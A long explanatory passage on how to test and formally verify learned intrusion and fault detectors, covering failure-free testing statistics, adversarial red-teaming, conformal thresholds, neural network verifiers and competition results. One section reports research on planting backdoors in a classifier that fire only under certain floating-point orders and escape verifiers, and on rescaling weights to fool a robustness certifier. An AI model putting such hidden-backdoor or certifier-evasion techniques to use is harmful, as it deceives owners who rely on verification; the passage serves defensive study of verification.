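The NRC's 2023 draft revision of *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* keeps the detection goal and the table. The NRC's list *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, updated in September 2026, still gives the 1997 version as the latest. In *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, NRC staff call that version technically out of date, partly because new technologies need different approaches to testing and acceptance.

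### Waiting for very rare failures

For false alarms, observation time takes the place of the number of trials. If false alarms arrive at random and at a constant rate, a period without any supports, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 3 divided by the length of the period. Three days without a false alarm support a rate of at most one a day. For a detector that checks once a second, about 35 days without one support a rate of at most one in a million checks.

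If a fleet of 10,000 devices is limited to one false alarm a year, the allowed rate is one per 10,000 device-years. To show that the detector meets this limit, the owner needs about 30,000 device-years of testing without a false alarm. That would take three years with the whole fleet, or 300 years in a laboratory with 100 devices. A single false alarm during the test would raise the total to about 47,000 device-years.

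Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to test their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To support a rate no higher than that, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20%, rather than just setting a limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

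Targets for aircraft software can be far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would run for an average of 114 years before one of them failed.

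They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. Extrapolating that trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program met the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that run slowly in use but quickly in testing. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 1.3 years. A learned detector can also score stored readings much faster than the sensor produced them, but replaying one week of readings a thousand times still gives only one week of evidence. A simulator could supply new readings faster, though the result would depend on how well the simulator imitates the plant.

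According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

### What the count assumes

Trials are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Suppose a team makes 300 intrusion attempts, 30 on each of ten days, and the detector catches them all. If the weather alone determined whether the detector caught all or none of a day's attempts, the team would have only ten independent results. Ten detections without a miss support a detection probability of at least 74%, compared with 99% for 300.

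Real dependence is usually weaker than that. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 30 trials a day and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones and support about 96%. The NRC has testers visit the segments in random order for a related reason. If they always tested one segment in the morning and another in the afternoon, they could mistake an effect of time of day for a difference between the segments.

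The number of independent trials also depends on the claim. Testing hundreds of needle positions in one server case gives good evidence about that case, but it is closer to a single trial for a claim about every server of the same model.

The trials must also resemble real use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this explicit by defining the failure probability as a weighted sum:

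failure probability = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × (1 if the output for x is wrong, 0 if it is right)

P(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x comes up in use. If the profile changes, so does the failure probability, even though the detector is the same. For example, a detector might catch 99.9% of intrusions when a server's fan is off and 50% when it is on. If the fan is off in 95% of the tests, the detector catches about 97% of intrusions in testing. If the fan is on 80% of the time in real use, the detector catches about 60% there.

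A team can correct for this if it knows which conditions matter and has enough trials in each. Otherwise, there may be no reliable way to convert one figure into the other. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the relevant differences between environments.

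Test results apply only to the version of the detector that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one, so a repaired program needs its own failure-free run. The NRC similarly asks for 30 new attempts after a repair. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights, so the old trials are weak evidence about the new version.

Testing several versions of a detector and reporting only the best result overstates how well that version works. Suppose a team builds 20 detectors that each catch 90% of intrusions, and gives each its own 29 trials. The chance that at least one misses nothing is 62%. If the team reports only that detector's result, 95% confidence that it catches more than 90% of intrusions is far too high. The team should run fresh trials on the detector it selects.

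### When the intruder chooses the method

All of these figures are averages over the mixture of intrusions in the tests, which an intruder doesn't have to follow. Suppose the tests draw equally from 100 methods, and the detector always catches 99 of them and never catches the last. Its average detection rate is 99%, and it has a 75% chance of catching every intrusion in 29 random trials. But an intruder who knows which method it misses can use that method and get in every time.

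An average does put some limit on the miss rate for a single method. If the overall miss rate is at most u, and a method makes up a share w of the trials, then

miss rate for that method ≤ u / w

If u is 1%, a method that makes up a tenth of the trials has a miss rate of at most 10%. For a method that makes up a hundredth of the trials, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. More trials can lower u, but they can't limit the miss rate of a method that nobody listed, because its share of the trials is zero.

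Goodfellow and Papernot write that testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, while security requires confidence in an upper bound. Random trials give an upper limit on how often the detector fails, but only for the mix of inputs the testers drew from, not for inputs an attacker selects.

The NRC guide partly addresses this problem because it assumes that intruders are determined and knowledgeable, and directs testers to the weakest spot. At a fence, an experienced tester can look for ditches, corners and places where the beams do not overlap. Testers cannot find the weak spots of a water-plant detector by inspecting its 510 input numbers, so they have to search for them by experiment.

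### Adaptive testing

In adaptive testing, a red team (testers who play the attacker) uses each result to choose its next attempt. Any miss it finds is a real weakness, even if random trials would have been unlikely to hit it. If it finds none, the zero-failure rule does not apply, because the attempts are neither random nor independent. The strength of the evidence then depends on the team's skill, budget and knowledge of the detector.

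Goodfellow and Papernot note that a classifier that withstands a fast method of altering its inputs may still fail against a slower, more thorough one. A good result can also mean that the researchers programmed the attack badly. To reduce that risk, they helped build CleverHans, a library of reference attacks that anyone can run. They go too far, though, in writing that high accuracy against one of its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", since by their own argument it shows only that this attack failed.

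An owner could make statistical inference possible again by treating each red team as one trial. If 29 teams, drawn at random from a population of capable attackers, worked independently and all failed, that would support the claim that at least 90% of attackers in that population would fail with the same time and information. Few owners could afford 29 teams, and the real intruder may come from a different population.

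### Starting from a prior belief

A 95% confidence level means that a detector below the target would rarely pass the test, not that a detector that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the target. To calculate that chance, an assessor has to state a prior probability that the detector meets the target, then use Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini work out the case of an observer who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t further hours without one is

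t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. If the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the median is a million hours.

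It is hard to justify a full prior distribution, so conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a limited belief, and the method assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. For example, suppose that design reviews and earlier tests make an assessor 80% confident that a detector's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and that the owner wants to claim at most 1%. The least favourable distribution puts the 80% at exactly 0.1% and the remaining 20% just above 1%. After n trials without a miss, the probability that the owner's claim is true is at least

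0.8 × 0.999^n / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

The guaranteed probability reaches 95% after 173 successful trials, or after 326 if the assessor starts with 50% confidence instead of 80%. If the assessor is 80% confident only that the miss rate is at most 1%, no number of successful trials raises the guaranteed probability above 80%, because the least favourable distribution then puts the miss rate either at 1% or just above it, and trials cannot distinguish the two.

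The approach therefore depends on good evidence from before the test. With conventional safety software, an assessor can sometimes assign a substantial probability to the program having no faults, and each hour without a failure raises that probability. Bensalem and colleagues think a perfect learned model is unlikely for any real-world application, because failures are too easy to find. They instead propose statistical guarantees for both the learned parts and the whole system.

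In 2025, a critic on a mailing list for safety engineers called Kalra and Paddock's assumptions simplistic. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, conceded that it is normally wrong to assume that the car and its use don't change, but argued that a claim without enough evidence even under those ideal conditions is certainly overoptimistic. Strigini and colleagues had since studied how much accident-free driving adds to developers' existing confidence, including when the car or its use changes. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the final confidence still depended heavily on the initial confidence.

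### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a counting argument to set the threshold. The team collects scores from n normal readings held out of training. It assumes that the next normal reading is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. If the team sets the threshold at the largest of the n scores, the next normal reading causes a false alarm only if its score exceeds all the others, which has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the model or the distribution.

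With 999 readings, the limit is one in a thousand. This limit holds on average over all the sets of readings the team might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold meets the limit, the team needs 2,995 independent readings, the same number as in the zero-failure rule.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a detector that scores every reading at random would satisfy it. A team with enough recorded intrusions could calibrate on those instead and limit the miss rate. That limit would hold only for intrusions exchangeable with the recorded ones, which excludes those by an intruder who studies the detector before choosing a method.

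Normal readings may not meet this condition either, as the many false alarms on Shi and colleagues' later SWaT readings suggest. They set their thresholds using training data, which conformal prediction avoids. Calibrating on separate readings from the same period would fix that flaw, but those readings would still differ from the later ones because the plant's behavior had changed.

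## How a verifier proves something about a neural network

A test shows what a detector does with the readings somebody tried. A proof can also cover readings that nobody has tried. To get one, an engineer writes a specification of the form

for every input x in the set D, the output f(x) meets the condition P

and gives it to a verifier along with the network's weights. A test runs the network on one x from D. It can refute the statement by finding an x whose output breaks P, but passing tests cannot establish it when D contains more inputs than anyone can try. The verifier uses the weights to calculate limits on the output that hold for all of D at once. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks P) or, if it runs out of time, "unknown".

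### Local robustness

The most common specification is local robustness, where D contains all readings close to one given reading x*. If x* raises an alarm, and the detector has score s and threshold t, the property is

for every x with |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for each sensor i: s(x) > t

Here ε is the largest change allowed in any one sensor, and all the sensors may change at once. If x* raises no alarm, the condition becomes s(x) ≤ t. Some definitions limit the straight-line distance between x and x* instead, which restricts the combined change.

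Local robustness doesn't mean that the decision is correct. If the detector misses an intrusion at x*, a proof of local robustness shows that it misses every similar reading too. The proof also doesn't show whether D contains the changes a real intruder could cause, which depends on the physical world.

Engineers can also specify monotonicity, for example that higher pressure never lowers the score, or require that inputs in a given range produce outputs in a given range.

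### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny detector takes two readings, x1 and x2, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.8)

score = h1 + h2

Many neural networks consist of layers of units that apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This detector raises an alarm if its score is above 0.1. For the reading (0.6, 0.4), both units output 0.2 and the score is 0.4, so the detector raises an alarm. The verifier tries to prove local robustness around this reading with ε = 0.1, meaning that the detector raises an alarm whenever x1 is in [0.5, 0.7] and x2 is in [0.3, 0.5].

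Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The expression x1 + x2 − 0.8 also ranges from 0 to 0.4. Each unit therefore outputs between 0 and 0.4, and the score lies between 0 and 0.8. A lower bound of 0 doesn't prove that the score exceeds 0.1.

The bound is correct but loose. The first unit outputs 0 only if x2 is 0.5, and the second only if x2 is 0.3, so they can never both output 0. Interval arithmetic cannot use this fact because it keeps only a separate range for each unit.

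Keeping the formulas solves the problem. Neither expression falls below 0 anywhere in D, so ReLU leaves both unchanged:

score = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.8) = 2·x1 − 0.8

The x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at least 0.5, the score is at least 0.2, and the alarm sounds for every reading in D.

In a deep network, each layer widens the intervals from the previous layer, so the looseness compounds. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, using 90 properties of networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared the interval bound with the smallest margin they could find by sampling, where the margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other answer. On 16 of the properties, the bound was too low by at least 200,000 times that margin.

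### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

In the hand-worked proof, ReLU changed nothing. Usually some units receive inputs that can be negative or positive within D, so their outputs are not linear. Linear bound propagation encloses each such unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1, and verifiers can tune α to tighten the result. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a bound that is a linear formula in the sensor readings. The extreme value of such a formula over D is easy to find, because each reading can be set separately to one end of its range.

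The same tiny detector gives an example. The reading (0.4, 0.4) has a score of 0 and raises no alarm. To prove that no false alarm occurs within ε = 0.04, the verifier has to show that the score never exceeds 0.1 when both readings are in [0.36, 0.44]. Both units now receive inputs between −0.08 and 0.08. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.16 on the score. The upper line for each unit is (z + 0.08)/2, and adding the two lines gives

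score ≤ x1 − 0.32 ≤ 0.12

This bound is tighter, but still above 0.1. Branch and bound tightens it further by splitting D and bounding each part separately. Suppose the verifier first splits D by the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 − x2 is negative or zero, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.08, so the score is at most 0.08. Where x1 − x2 is positive, the first unit outputs exactly x1 − x2, but the upper line for the second still gives a bound of 0.12. The verifier splits this part again, by the sign of x1 + x2 − 0.8. If that is negative or zero, the score is x1 − x2, which is at most 0.08. If it is positive, the score is 2·x1 − 0.8, which is also at most 0.08. The three parts cover all of D, so no reading in D causes a false alarm.

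Two undecided units could have required four cases, but a good bound let the verifier finish one part without splitting it further. With n undecided units there can be up to 2^n cases, so a verifier's speed depends on how early its bounds let it stop splitting.

### Soundness, completeness and difficulty

A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one proves every true property if it has enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since it failed to prove a true property of the tiny detector. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Branch and bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, because with enough splits every unit is either on or off, and the network is then linear in each case.

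A verifier can take a very long time to finish. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that could always quickly decide whether one exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast general method.

One of those problems is deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, and a small network can encode such a formula. For the clause "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Other units can rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that can decide whether some input satisfies all the clauses can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

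Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 networks built this way from formulas with up to 100 variables. The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size, but it has a small chance of error. The owner makes many copies of a reading, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the more common decision as the detector's output. A small change to the original reading barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the result when one decision has a large majority.

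Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019. If the winning decision has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, it remains the winner for every reading within a straight-line distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The owner can estimate p with the zero-failure rule. If 2,995 noisy copies all raise an alarm, p is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, and σ = 0.1 gives R = 0.31. If an attacker spread that change evenly over the 510 inputs of the water-plant detector, each could move by only about 0.014.

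The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original network, so the deployed detector must evaluate many noisy copies of every reading. The noise can also hide weak signs of an intrusion. A larger σ gives a larger R for the same p, but usually makes the vote closer and less accurate.

Sampling can also support a weaker kind of claim. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with a mode based on conformal inference. It runs the network on inputs sampled from D and gives a probabilistic guarantee about the outputs, even for networks too large for an exact proof. But the guarantee may hold only for most inputs in D, and an attacker may look for the exceptions. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, covers every reading within R, and its guarantee is probabilistic only because p has to be estimated.

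### What the tools can prove

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, is the best guide to what current tools can do. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each property. A tool settles a property by proving it or by finding a valid counterexample.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 properties in the main track. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It won again in 2026, when it settled 3,164 of 3,373 properties (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

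Almost a third of the 2026 properties concern very small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Without them, its share falls to 91%. Results for some of the other networks vary widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
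| Wear of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

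In the original study, some of the collision-avoidance properties took days to verify and others never finished. α,β-CROWN can now prove or disprove many of them in about two seconds.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 properties unsettled. The size of D matters more, because a larger D leaves more units undecided, and some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change. Transformers are also harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products less well than they fit ReLU.

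The component-wear networks are the closest to an intrusion detector, since they read several sensors over a window of time. Seven tools settled all 62 of their properties. But the robustness properties among them allow only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs to change, by 5% to 40%. The vision-transformer properties allow every pixel to change, but only by 1/255 of its range. In another set, on camera movement, D covers shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

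Proofs can cover much larger sets when the network is small and has few inputs. One benchmark contains safety checks for control systems with two to six state variables. Its 12 properties cover the entire permitted range of states, and three tools settled all of them.

Some properties remain hard to verify even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the 2026 competition, a contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of them, using about 35 days of computing time on those alone.

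### When the deployed network computes something else

These proofs usually apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In double precision, both give 1.

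The order in which a network adds numbers depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. A verifier that accounts for rounding in its own calculations produces bounds that contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds can still exclude a result that the deployed network produces by adding the same numbers in a different order.

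To exploit this, they took a classifier of handwritten digits and added units that compute sums like the ones above, whose output depends on the precision or the order of addition. In some computing environments, these units activate a backdoor that changes the classifier's answers. Accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. On one graphics processor, a network got almost every image wrong when it received images one at a time and almost every image right when it received ten at a time.

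The team ran eight verifiers on five such networks, using 100 test images. A verifier detected the backdoor if it did not certify any of the images as robust.

| What activates the backdoor | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
|---|---|---|
| A different numerical precision | missed | missed |
| Order of addition, easy version | caught | caught |
| Order of addition, harder version | missed | caught |
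| Order of addition, hardest version | missed | missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder version to luck, since some verifiers use wider intervals or happen to add in a different order. The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried. They still count it as a miss because another environment could activate it, and a sound verifier should account for that.

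Somebody has to plant a backdoor like this, so the result matters most to an owner who doesn't trust the network's supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny. The hand-worked proof showed a score of at least 0.2 against a threshold of 0.1, and that margin of at least 0.1 is well above such errors.

Rounding can still change the result in cases very close to the threshold. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property only on some hardware. They scored the competition once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking the property. With the tolerance, wrong answers in the main track rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. Under the 2026 rules, a tool gets credit for some near misses, but a near miss no longer counts against another tool's proof.

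### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can contain bugs. If it reports a false counterexample, the owner can find out by running the network on that input. A false proof is more dangerous because it can't be checked so simply.

The competition has the same difficulty, because nobody knows the right answer in advance for most properties. A claimed proof therefore stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, while the next best tool proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. However, ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its extra 77 proofs should be treated with some caution.

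Some leading tools gave wrong answers in the main track. Ladner and colleagues count 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave no wrong answers and settled 3,108 properties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

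To test verifiers against known answers, Troxell and colleagues built 225 properties and proved mathematically that each one is true. Some of the networks extend the hand-worked example. Their units come in pairs, and either unit in a pair can output 0, but never both at once. Within ten minutes per property, the verifier PyRAT proved all 14 properties of these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 13, Marabou proved 2 and nnenum proved none.

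Several of the five tested verifiers reported counterexamples to true properties, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when ε was 99.9% of the largest value for which the property holds. In a separate test on false properties, a bug caused one popular verifier to report that it had proved some of them. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and verified code

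An owner who controls the deployed hardware can close part of the gap between the proof and the running network. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if the order of operations never varies and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding.

They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit and lets designers limit the rounding error. If the tiny detector stores numbers in thousandths, the reading (0.6, 0.4) becomes (600, 400), and the score is 200 + 200 = 400, which is above the threshold of 100. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as every number fits in the available storage. Multiplying by fractional weights still requires rounding, and the proof has to account for it.

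Verifiers only partly support quantized networks. Tumlin and colleagues' tool can model the rounding of stored weights, but not yet the fixed-point calculations. With 8-bit rounding allowed for in one layer of a digit classifier, the tool verified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

Proving a verifier's own code correct guards against bugs in the verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. For each pair of outputs, the certifier calculates a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how much the gap between the two outputs can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the winning output leads every other output by more than ε times the L for that pair, no input change of size ε or less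 can alter the decision.

The same reasoning works for the tiny detector, whose hidden layer stretches any change by at most √2 and whose final sum stretches it by at most another √2, so L is 2. At (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.3 above the threshold, so the alarm holds for every input within a distance of 0.15. The corners of the original set D are 0.141 away, so this proves the same property. In larger networks, multiplying the layers' limits often gives a much looser bound, because the change that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most.

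Tobler and colleagues had found exploitable flaws in an earlier, unverified certifier of this type. In one attack, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged but made the certifier calculate an L that was far too small. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. For 8,682 of those images, the team found changes within that limit that altered the network's answer.

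The new certifier's proof rules out this flaw. Its calculations use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, though the team acknowledges that some other floating-point problems remain. The team chose a simple method partly because formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. For more complex verifiers, the VNN-COMP organisers' long-term goal is to require each tool to output a proof along with its answer. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof, so the owner would not have to trust the verifier.

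## What has been proved about working detectors

Companies rarely use learned detectors for network intrusions. Flood attributes this to doubts about the detectors' reliability and to decisions that are hard to interpret. A proof could help with both problems, but few teams have tried to prove anything about an intrusion detector. Flood and colleagues believe they were the first to apply a deterministic verifier, which gives a proof rather than a probability, to an intrusion detector. Their detector reads network traffic instead of physical sensors.

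### Global rules for network traffic

The detector examines a flow, the series of packets that two computers exchange over one connection. For each of the first ten packets, it records the size, the direction, the delay since the previous packet and the flags, which are markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection. It also records the transport protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two computers. These 42 numbers are each scaled to between 0 and 1. The detector is a neural network with two hidden layers and about 44,000 parameters, and it labels each flow "malicious" or "benign".

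The team decided against local robustness as the main property because it suits network traffic badly. Two attacks with the same purpose can have very different packet sizes and delays, so a small neighbourhood around one recorded attack contains few of the others. They wrote global rules instead. A global rule applies to every input that meets a stated condition, whether or not the input resembles a recorded flow. The simplest one concerns scans by nmap, a program that probes a computer for open connections:

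if the time since the last flow is at most β, and the first three packets are close in size to those of a standard scan, the output is "malicious"

All the other inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

To write such rules, the team sorted the features into three groups:

- A **related** feature bears directly on the decision. When someone floods a web server with requests, the time since the last flow is very short, so a rule can require the output "malicious" whenever that time is below a limit.
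- A **bounded** feature can vary within a stated interval without changing the output. The size of a request for a web page varies naturally, so small differences should not matter. The network can still react to a very large request, which might carry an attack.
- An **unknown** feature has no stated relationship to the output, and the network learns from the data how to use it. For floods, the packet flags might belong in this group.

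Rules that contain "or" take a lot of computation to verify. If each of ten packets can travel in either direction, the verifier has 2^10 = 1,024 cases to check. The team reduced the number of checks from 1,024 to 16 by keeping only four patterns of packet direction, which cover about 60% of the malicious training data. As a result, the rules guarantee nothing about flows with other patterns.

The main experiment concerned denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server or keep its connections busy. Of its four rules, one requires the network to classify malformed connections as malicious, and another requires it to classify well-formed, infrequent web traffic as benign. The other two cover rapid repeated requests and connections with abnormal delays, and both should require the output "malicious". The paper's rule for rapid requests ends in "benign", which is almost certainly a misprint.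 If an error like this were present in both training and verification, the verifier would prove the wrong rule.

Most first drafts of a rule failed. When the verifier Marabou returned a counterexample, a person checked whether it could occur in real traffic. For example, a rule about benign traffic might fail only because the neural network classifies flows with a negative duration as malicious. Such flows can't exist, so the team would add a condition excluding them. Some rules took more than 40 counterexamples and revisions, and each counterexample took about 30 seconds to compute.

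The team also trained the network to fit the rules, using a search program to look for inputs on which it broke a rule and adding them to the training data with the correct label. Before this step, they could not verify any property of the nmap detector, even with narrower limits. Afterwards, they verified all the global rules in about eight minutes.

### What the rules improved and what they cover

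The team trained the denial-of-service detector on a 2017 data set and tested it on a 2018 data set and on attacks they generated themselves, with different bandwidths and page sizes. They also tested it on password guessing against SSH (remote login) and FTP (file transfer), a type of attack absent from its training data. Half of the test flows were malicious, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The paper labels the scores both F1 and accuracy.

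| Test data | Ordinary training | Training with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, 2018 data | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service, generated | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| SSH password guessing, 2018 data | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FTP password guessing, generated | 0.49 | 0.89 |

LUCID, a more complex published detector, scored 0.54 and 0.55 on the two denial-of-service tests. Detectors in this field often perform far worse on datasets they weren't trained on, so the small network's improvements are large for its size.

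The team also trained a network only to be locally robust, and verified that it was, with ε = 0.1, around each input point. It scored just 0.58 on the test data. Robustness alone therefore brought almost no benefit, and the earlier improvement probably came from the knowledge in the rules. Floods and password guessing both involve many connections in quick succession, and the rules train the network to detect that pattern. They would be much less help against attacks without it, such as slow password guessing.

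Flood and colleagues also counted how many recorded flows meet the conditions of the verified rules. The attack rules cover 83% of the malicious flows in the denial-of-service test data and 57% in the SSH data, and the proof guarantees an alarm for these flows. The rules for benign traffic cover only 2.2% and 0.12% of the benign flows in the same two datasets, so the proof rules out false alarms for few of them. The team still finds these figures encouraging, since the rules describe only particular kinds of benign traffic.

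The same approach works on larger networks but takes much longer. Verifying the rule for benign web traffic took 41 seconds on the original network and five and a half hours on one with 2.8 million parameters. The larger network had 65 times as many parameters and took 480 times as long to verify.

### Fires and mechanical faults

Three case studies apply verifiers to detectors that read physical sensors or a simulation of them. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studies an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) checks networks that classify friction faults in a reaction wheel, a motor-driven disc that turns a satellite. *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina) checks networks that classify faults in a simulated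 elevator.

These detectors find fires and faults, such as worn bearings, rather than intruders who can learn which readings a detector misses and then produce them.

| Detector and property | Network | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire: a stronger fire signal never lowers the score below its starting value | 92,481 parameters, 1,250 inputs | Proved for 1,134 of 2,011 images, with counterexamples for the other 877 | Under 5 minutes per image |
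| Wildfire: the score stays above the threshold for every plausible blur, position and intensity | The same, plus an 18,521-parameter model of blur | Proved for 548 images, with 212 counterexamples and 1,251 timeouts | 2.2 hours per proof on average |
| Satellite: noise does not change the class | Two networks with one hidden layer of 10 units each | Varies with the kind and strength of noise | Marabou settled every query |
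| Elevator: local robustness of the fault classifier | Three networks, about 6,600 to 32,500 parameters, 187 inputs | Proved for all three at ε = 0.001, two at 0.01 and none at 0.1 | 8 to 25 seconds per query |

The wildfire system has two networks. The first picks out suspicious regions in infrared images, and the second gives each region a score. The team verified only the second, which compares a 25 × 25 pixel region with the same region in an earlier image. For the first property, they planted an artificial fire signal t in a real background b and varied its strength s:

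image = b + s·t

Since b and t are fixed, the image depends only on s. The team built this formula into the network as an extra first layer, so the verifier had to search only the values of s from 1 to 2 rather than all values of 1,250 pixels. The property compares each score with the score at s = 1. It is weaker than full monotonicity, because the score can rise and then fall as long as it stays at or above its starting value.

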